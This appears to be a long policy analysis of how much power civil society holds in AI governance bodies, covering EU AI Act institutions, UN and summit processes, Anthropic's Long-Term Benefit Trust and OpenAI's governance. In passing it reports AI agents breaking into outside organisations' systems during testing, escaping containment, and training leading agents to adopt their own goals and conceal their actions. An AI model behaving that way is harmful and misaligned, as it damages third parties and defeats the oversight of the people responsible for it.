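Other companies accepted binding terms without a disaster. PVH and Tchibo did so before Rana Plaza. In Florida, the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' group, won binding agreements from fast-food companies and other tomato buyers after boycotts and years of campaigning. Taco Bell signed first, in 2005. The Accord has gained members long after news coverage of Rana Plaza faded.

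The Accord may have grown partly because joining costs brands little. Factories pay for most of the repairs, while brands gain a respected way to show that they check their suppliers. Germany has required large companies to make such checks since 2023, so some recent signatories may be responding to that law. Ahlquist and Mosley note that there is relatively little research on why firms join private initiatives, and nobody has worked out how much each of these motives matters to the Accord's 300 brands.

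The failed agreement of 2012 probably helped in 2013 as well, because when the brands suddenly needed something to sign, labour groups already had a text that provided for an independent inspector, public reports and binding obligations.

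## What can civil society do in the public bodies that oversee AI?

Under the Bangladesh Accord, a union could take a brand to arbitration without first winning a vote. No civil society group has a comparable right in the main public bodies that oversee AI, although some have far more power over companies than the Accord had. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a large AI model, test the model and, as a last resort, fine the company or take the model off the market. A seat connected to such a body could matter a great deal if its holder could trigger those powers.

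Officials' duty to respond to civil society varies from body to body. Groups that attend the AI summits or the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance can speak at some sessions, but governments need not respond. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for AI models collected comments from groups and then made the decisions alone. The EU's Advisory Forum can give a formal opinion when officials ask for one, and on a few subjects they must ask. The EU's Scientific Panel has the strongest right, because it can send officials an alert that they must act on or close within two weeks. But its members are individual experts, and no outside group chooses them.

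### The EU's Advisory Forum

The AI Act created the Advisory Forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board, on which EU governments sit. *Article 67* of the Act requires "a balanced selection of stakeholders" from industry, start-ups, smaller companies, civil society and academia. The membership must balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and smaller companies with larger ones. The Commission, not the groups represented, appoints the members, who serve for two years.

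In June 2026 the European Commission chose 174 members for the AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applicants. According to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), 36 of them, or 21%, represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL, which has a member in the Forum, contrasts this share with the balance that the Act requires.

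The figure does not show whether the Commission broke the rule. Universities are also non-commercial, so the Forum could be evenly split if 51 of the other 138 members came from universities or similar institutions. But trade associations often register as non-profits, so the number of campaign groups could be below 36.

Five organisations also have permanent places: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and the three European standards organisations. Two of the standards organisations run JTC 21, the committee where company staff and consultants far outnumbered civil society. Ordinary members take part unpaid, as CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025) noted. Taking part unpaid is harder for a small group than for a company.

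### Nine months without a Forum

Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Forum first met on 19 June 2026. Between those dates, officials worked on guidelines for the Act's prohibitions and for high-risk systems, and the EU debated the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act.

In April, 30 organisations and five individuals protested to the head of the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on the most capable models. Their letter, which Statewatch published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, complained that discussion of the Act was taking place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, making it hard for groups without established contacts in Brussels to contribute. *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, by the digital rights network EDRi, added that consultation on the Omnibus had consisted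 of "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry.

The delay is close to a real empty-seat test because the same officials applied the same law first without the Forum and then with it. The test has no result yet. At its second meeting, in November 2026, the Forum was still discussing which subjects to work on, and it had given little advice whose effect anyone could trace. Many of the signatories also had other ways to reach officials, and they used the letter to welcome the consultations that the AI Office had held outside the Forum.

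### What the Forum may advise on

Article 67 lets the Forum draw up opinions and other written advice "at the request of the Board or the Commission". On a literal reading, it cannot issue a formal opinion on a subject that officials would prefer to avoid. It can set up sub-groups and invite outside experts, and it must publish an annual report, which members could use to record views that neither body requested.

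Articles 40 and 41 of the Act require the Commission to consult the Advisory Forum, among others, when it prepares a request for standards and when it drafts common specifications (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). Common specifications are rules the Commission can write itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver adequate standards. The Commission can reject the Forum's advice.

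The duty to consult the Forum came too late for the most important request, which the Commission sent to the standards organisations in May 2023, three years before the Forum existed. The Forum may have more influence if the resulting standards fall short and the Commission turns to common specifications. Civil society would then comment on a text written by public officials instead of trying to follow JTC 21's many drafts.

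On 16 November 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, represents non-commercial interests. Her organisation had signed the April letter about the delay. Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese data analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial interests. The co-chairs will lead the Forum and speak for it for two years, which gives civil society an equal share of the leadership despite its smaller share of the seats.

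The AI Office had brought a list of possible subjects to the same meeting. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, along with the Forum's future work. Both subjects are important, but the AI Office drew up the list, and Bachrach and Baratz argued that setting the agenda is a form of power.

### How much would a vote be worth?

The members also adopted rules of procedure in November. The Commission's announcement mentions a decision-making framework but gives no voting threshold, and the rules do not appear to be public.

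The power of the 36 non-profit members would depend heavily on the voting threshold. If each of the 174 members had one vote and a simple majority sufficed, an opinion would need 88 votes, so the non-profits would need 52 allies to pass one. A two-thirds rule would require 116 votes, so they would need 80 allies to pass an opinion but only 23 to block one. If the Forum instead required separate majorities of its commercial and non-commercial members, and each group had 87, the non-profits would need only eight allies to control the non-commercial vote.

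Blocking power is less useful in the Forum than it was at the Forest Stewardship Council, because the Commission can go ahead without the Forum's opinion. A veto could even harm the groups that used it, since the Forum would then give no opinion on the subject they cared about. A minority on an advisory body would probably benefit more from the right to publish a dissenting opinion next to the majority's.

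### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission lists 60 members, appointed in a personal capacity in June 2026. Most work in academia, and others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair. The members also include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

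The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. These rules are much stricter than the Forum's, which allow companies to sit as members.

The panel's distinctive power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. It works as follows:

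1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, they need reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or that it meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The Act presumes that it does if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.
2. The alert must identify a contact at the company, describe the facts and give reasons. It can include information that the panel has gathered itself.
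3. A majority of all members must support it. That means 31 of the 60, however many take part. If only 45 voted, 31 would be 69% of them.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. The period starts only when the alert is complete, and officials can postpone that by asking for more information.
5. The AI Office then either uses its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting changes, or closes the alert.

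The panel can force a decision but not an investigation, because the Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. If officials refuse the panel's request for information, the regulation requires them to give reasons. It does not require reasons when they close an alert, and the panel has no right of appeal.

Under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, a public interest group could go to court if the regulator failed to act. The panel cannot, so a company that won over the AI Office could expect it to close the panel's alerts. The company would still risk embarrassment, because 31 prominent scientists would know they had warned of a danger and officials had done nothing.

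It is unclear how far members could say so in public. They must not disclose confidential information. The regulation requires opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but does not specifically mention alerts.

### Access to evidence

The panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence from companies. The rapporteur, a member the Commission has put in charge of a task, can request information from a provider if at least a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The AI Office then judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves the request, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, can see the information. Most members voting on an alert might therefore have to trust three colleagues' reading of documents they had never seen.

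Other rules give officials further influence over the panel. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide its secretariat, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, so alerts that members initiate themselves appear to be unpaid.

Civil society groups have no formal role in these procedures, but they can supply evidence. Suppose a non-profit finds that a released model will help users attack hospital computers. Its delegate on the Advisory Forum could raise the problem at a meeting, but the Forum could not issue an opinion unless officials asked for one. Three members of the Scientific Panel could propose a hearing where the non-profit could present its findings, and the Commission would have to publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Twenty members could ask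 for the company's own test results, and 31 could send an alert.

### Has the panel sent an alert?

No alert is publicly known as of early December 2026. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission gained full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts during that year. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months.

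The first serious test came almost at once, in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission would gain its new powers within days and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff.

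On 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to explain every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had since changed.

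The panel's October meeting covered whether people can still monitor what models are doing. In November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised a report that the Commission was asking companies about the same issue. This is the best evidence so far that an expert seat in EU AI governance has changed something. The panel may have prompted the question, but officials may also have been reading the same news as the experts. No earlier draft of the questions is public, so outsiders cannot check whether the panel's discussion changed them.

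The power to send an alert may have helped even though nobody used it, because an official who knows that 31 members could force a decision has a reason to take those members' questions seriously beforehand. This would be another case of Friedrich's anticipated reactions, and it would be just as hard to prove.

An alert might also fail for legal reasons. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. If it does not, the AI Office could have nothing to enforce after an alert about such a model.

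Groups outside the panel have used publicity instead. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also noted that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

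### Who wrote the code of practice?

The consultation on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ended in 2025, so its results are easier to judge than the Forum's. The code describes how developers can comply with the Act's rules. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it get a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

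The Commission chose independent experts to draft the EU AI Code of Practice (EPRS 2025), and thirteen of them led the process. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) describe four working groups with expert chairs, which took comments from nearly 1,000 companies, civil society groups and academics starting in September 2024. Participants could comment on successive drafts but did not vote on the text.

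By several accounts, the largest companies had more opportunities to be heard during the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process and concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" (Kroet (2025), *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Other participants could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The campaigners also complained to the EU's ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest among the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet (2025), *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

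Civil society groups did not all agree about the process for drafting the EU's AI code of practice. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records that some praised it as inclusive, while finding that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Even when a process is open to a thousand participants, a small group may be unable to read each draft before the deadline.

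Changes between drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are better evidence of civil society's influence than the number of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper in early 2025. The drafters presented a third draft in March, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes as having a more streamlined structure. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), participants protested that this draft had moved child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of voluntary measures.

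The text had moved in the direction Meta wanted, though Meta may not have caused the change. The drafters may have decided for themselves that the Act supported only a narrower list of compulsory risks. Either way, participation had not been enough to keep those protections in the main text.

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the talks on the EU's AI code of practice on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reports that the group left because it believed the code did not protect the right to information and technology companies had "overwhelming influence" over the talks. There is no evidence that the departure changed the code. The drafters missed the AI Act's 2 May deadline, and the Commission published the final version in July.

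Companies had more leverage than non-profits because a voluntary code is of little use unless developers sign it. The drafters had to consider what companies would accept, but they could finish the code without any particular non-profit. Meta still refused to sign. Leaders of large European companies thought the Act and the code went too far, and the US government also objected to the draft.

The video and human rights group WITNESS judged the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI a significant step towards transparency and fundamental rights. However, its paper *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* criticises the "closed-doors process" with industry and asks for a part in future updates. Companies that sign the code already have a regular channel through its Signatory Taskforce, but campaign groups are not eligible to sign. The taskforce has met at least four times, according to the European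 Commission.

### The American and British institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both test advanced AI models. They are government offices, so officials appoint their leaders and decide what to test and what to publish.

The American center belongs to NIST, the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in June 2025. Its consortium opened in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities, non-profits and other organisations, which signed research agreements with NIST. Members could help develop guidelines and testing methods but had no vote on what the institute did. The agreements gave companies and non-profits the same formal status, though testers need leading models, which non-profits usually don't own.

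The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When its name changed, it was testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and Parliament had given it no powers. Outsiders could read the research and evaluations it chose to release, and researchers could apply for its grants. Civil society groups had no seat from which to request a test or challenge its result.

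The British government has since set up a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, to build trust in AI and help the economy grow, according to Computer Weekly's June report, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Assurance means checking that AI systems work as their makers claim, so the consortium could affect how auditors treat AI products. But the consortium's aims would suit companies that sell AI at least as well as groups worried about its harms.

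### The UN, the ITU and the AI summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whom it appoints on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The panel has no regulator to alert, but it can publish. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the panel's first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face. The panel blamed neglected cybersecurity, but thought it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

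It released the brief unedited on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The EU panel can make officials reach a decision, perhaps out of public view, while the UN panel can publish its findings but has no power to make anyone decide. Bengio sits on both panels, so he could raise the same evidence in either, subject to the EU panel's confidentiality rules.

Governments discuss such findings at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 after months of consultations. Civil society, academics and companies take part, but member states lead the process. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that the Dialogue's co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, finished their work with an 18-page public summary in September. New co-chairs will try to reach common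 understandings at the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. A group that wants to influence those understandings will probably have more success persuading a friendly government beforehand than speaking at the session.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has set up an AI for Good Global Commission. In ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (July 2026), more than 45 organisations and experts asked for strong representation of civil society and academia on it. They were still asking for places, a much earlier stage than arguing about votes. It remains unclear how the ITU selects the commission's members and what the commission can decide.

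The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The host government sets the programme and controls who can enter. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how civil society has gained access to the summits without gaining much influence. Paris had a steering committee with members from several sectors but restricted access to the main summit. New Delhi put civil society sessions on the main programme but excluded civil society on the day heads of state and company executives attended. Hickok and colleagues write that organisers "granted" participation rather than negotiating it.

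Hickok and her colleague Jason Pielemeier run the Global Network Initiative, and all four writers come from organisations that would benefit from a larger role for civil society. But their complaint about the summits' structure is easy to check. The summits have no secretariat, no settled way to choose the next host and no system for tracking whether anyone keeps the promises made at the last one. More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, whose commitments are voluntary. A civil society group that got a sentence into the declaration would have no procedure to use if a government or company ignored it.

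Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The summits have no permanent rules, so civil society has to argue for access each time, usually at short notice and with new officials.

### The bodies compared

The table is ordered roughly from the strongest formal right to the weakest. The entries for the American and British institutes describe their arrangements in 2024 and 2025.

| Body | Who appoints | Who decides | What outsiders or independent experts can do | What the public can see |
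|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission | AI Office and Commission | 31 of 60 experts can force a decision on an alert, but not an investigation | Members, their interests and most opinions, with no express rule on alerts |
| EU Advisory Forum | European Commission | Commission, with advice also going to the AI Board | Give opinions on request, with compulsory consultation on standards requests and common specifications | Members and an annual report |
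| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | Commission chose the drafters | Drafters wrote the text, and companies chose whether to sign | Comment on drafts | Drafts and the final code, but not all meetings with companies |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | The panel decides its findings, and governments decide whether to act | Publish findings | Its briefs and reports |
| US center's consortium | NIST accepted members | US officials | Contribute to guidelines and testing methods | What NIST publishes |
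| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British officials | Collaborate on research or apply for grants | Research and evaluations that it releases |
| UN Global Dialogue | Member states lead the process | Member states | Take part in consultations and sessions | Co-chairs' summary |
| AI summits | Host government invites | Governments that sign the declaration | Attend and speak at some sessions | Declarations and some working group results |
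| ITU AI for Good Global Commission | Unclear | Unclear | Groups were still asking for representation in July 2026 | Unclear |

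## Who holds independent power in bodies that AI companies create or fund?

Officials choose the members of most public AI bodies. In bodies that AI companies set up, either the company chooses the members or the first appointees choose their successors. Many of these members are academics or heads of non-profits. Companies call them independent, which usually means they neither work for the company nor have a financial stake in it.

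A civil society seat differs from a company-appointed one because an outside group sends the person who fills it and can replace them. Suppose a company picks one professor for its board and a consumer organisation sends another. The two may have the same views, but only the consumer organisation's professor represents a group that can ask why she agreed to something, or campaign if she loses a vote. The company's pick may still have more legal power. A company director can vote to dismiss the chief executive, which no NGO delegate to the Global Network Initiative can do.

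### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. Shareholders normally elect the directors, but in 2023 Anthropic gave part of that power to a separate trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes special Class T shares that let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two and eventually three.

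Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and public policy and no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The first five included the heads of two global health charities, Evidence Action and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, but the charities had no right to those places and could not name replacements. This differs from Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of a contestable seat, since no rival group can claim a trustee's place.

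By October 2026 the board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Investors with preferred shares had elected one. The Trust could elect four, but one of those seats was empty. The three directors it had chosen were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

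While one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, its three directors could only tie the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. The Trust's directors therefore needed at least one more vote to pass anything he opposed. The Trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

The Trust's power also depends on who can change its terms. Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes would be made with the trustees' consent, but that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could alter the Trust without it. The required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It added that the company and groups of long-term stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. No outside organisation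 has that right, so a safety group that thought the trustees were neglecting their duty could only complain publicly.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
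| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes directors who make up a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned at first by Anthropic's seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that only Class A shares were for sale. The new investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters, however many shares they buy.

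The Trust kept its majority on the board, but control of everything else changed. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a merger or a change to the company's charter generally needs the approval of the board and then of the stockholders. The Trust's directors can stop such a proposal in the board vote if they vote together, and the founders can stop it in the stockholder vote. Each side therefore has blocking power, but the founders also run the company day to day, so they have far more initiating power.

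The listing also seems to have changed who could overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees do so together. On that reading, the trustees are protected from an outside investor who wants faster profits, but less so from the managers and staff whose decisions they are supposed to check. The founders would still need the employees' support, and the employees might side with the Trust in a dispute about safety.

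Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The backgrounds of the three directors listed in October support this view, since all three made their careers running large organisations and none in AI safety. That doesn't show how they vote, though, and no public record shows the Trust's directors overruling the founders.

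### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board has already tested how much power legal control gives it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a commercial subsidiary, which the non-profit's board controlled. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI, namely Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

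On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody seriously disputed their authority to remove the two men from those positions.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to much of its technology, so it could offer people who left OpenAI a place to continue their work. On 20 November it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

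Most of the NGOs that left governance bodies got nothing for it because companies could manage without them, whereas OpenAI could not manage if nearly all its staff left. The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. More than 90% of the workforce made the threat, so few people could expect others to leave on their behalf. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

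The directors could have kept to their decision and let the staff leave. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". But a mass departure would have moved the staff and much of the technology to Microsoft, where a non-profit board would have had no control over either.

The board's silence may have contributed to its defeat. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the directors and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If the board had said this at the start, some employees might have hesitated to back him. But a law firm's review for the new board attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust. It found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, though the old board had acted within its discretion.

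Delegates from outside organisations would have had some advantages in this crisis, because their organisations could have publicly explained the decision and campaigned for it. But they could not have kept the engineers from leaving. The board's seats passed the empty-seat test for about four days, until the side with the better outside option won.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

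In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Former employees, academics and a coalition of dozens of California non-profits asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Both had authority because OpenAI's parent was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general's offices.

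The campaigners had no seats at OpenAI. Like the opponents of the .org sale, they turned to a public official who could go to court. OpenAI also faced pressure from Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to stop the conversion.

OpenAI completed a revised version of the plan on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, while Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation controls the corporation despite its minority stake, because it alone appoints the directors and can remove them.

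Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- on safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders;
- the Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the foundation, with power to require safeguards and to halt the release of a model;
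- the committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not be one of its directors;
- within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the corporation's board;
- the attorneys general must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The fourth condition points to the main weakness, which is the overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Any challenge to the corporation's directors would therefore have had to come from a foundation board made up almost entirely of those same directors. Having two directors who sit only on the foundation's board would make it easier for somebody to object, but on a board of eight they would need three allies to win a simple majority.

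The committee's power to halt a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Staff who would resign over Altman's removal might accept a month's delay to fix a security problem. The attorneys general can also enforce OpenAI's agreement, whereas Anthropic's Trust has no outside enforcer. Charities and campaigners still have no direct right to make the attorneys general act.

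The attorneys general also did not reserve a place on the foundation's board or safety committee for an outside group. In 2025 OpenAI convened a temporary commission, whose members included the farmworkers' leader Dolores Huerta, to advise on its philanthropy. Huerta had long spoken for an organised constituency, but the commission could only make recommendations, mostly about how to spend money.

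### The Frontier Model Forum and the proposed standards authority

AI companies have also formed bodies with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and good practice, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only organisations that build and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) could join, which ruled out campaign groups, unions and nearly all universities.

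The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives, and said they would consult civil society on the Forum's design. An advisory board would still leave the member companies in charge. The Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, but he worked for the Forum and did not represent Brookings. Outside experts had a clearer role in a research fund of more than $10 million that the companies and several philanthropists set up, as some of these experts sat on the committee that advised on its grants.

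The Forum therefore has the opposite problem to the Partnership on AI, where non-profits made up over half the members but companies could ignore the results. Companies might take the Forum's work more seriously because they write it themselves and share information they would not give critics, but no outsider can object when the members agree on a practice that suits them all.

By October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a more ambitious body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the companies would fund the body, which would coordinate incident reporting and tests of models before release. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

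Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it, and the new authority has no such overseer. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and federal law requires nearly all of them to join, so they cannot resign and keep working. An AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave a voluntary authority.

FINRA also has more governors from outside the industry than from within it. If the AI companies copied that rule, they would have to give up their majority. The outside seats would be independent rather than civil society seats, because no investors' organisation elects FINRA's public governors.

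### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

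1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

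The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company then agreed to set up its own team to oversee model safety, appoint an outside auditor and announce a dated plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check whether it is keeping its commitments.

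Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay it. The published commitments include no list of approved auditors, test of their independence or deadline for their work. The Global Network Initiative at least accredits the assessors its members may hire. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more honestly once factories stopped choosing and paying them, which is a reason to doubt that the companies' looser arrangement will work. Only six companies have committed, so an auditor with two of them as clients would lose half its work under the accord if one left.

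Another problem is that auditors start a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company writes its own internal standards, so an auditor might find that a company meets its standard without being able to say that the standard is adequate.

The auditors' reports go to the committee of the company's board, and the published commitments don't require companies to send them to the government or the public. A committee's independence also depends on who elects the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could vote out a committee member whose findings he disliked. Anthropic's committee could include directors whom the Trust elects, who have more protection.

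Civil society has no role in these arrangements. The task force consists of officials, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, with no provision for outsiders to attend. A non-profit that tests AI models could win a contract as an external evaluator and might discover a great deal, but it would be a supplier, and its contract would determine whether it could publish its findings.

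Outsiders might have some recourse through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which can bring a case against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise. Austin reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several of the signatories and was then appointed to the task force that works with them. He could use what he learns in one role in the other, but a campaigner might reasonably wonder whether he would pursue a company for neglecting safety when the Trump administration wants faster development. Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down.

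### The case for keeping decisions inside

In its filing, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026) reports. This reflects a reasonable worry that public investors would press a listed company to release models early. Founders with 50.1% of the vote can ignore that pressure more easily than a board that depends on ordinary shareholders.

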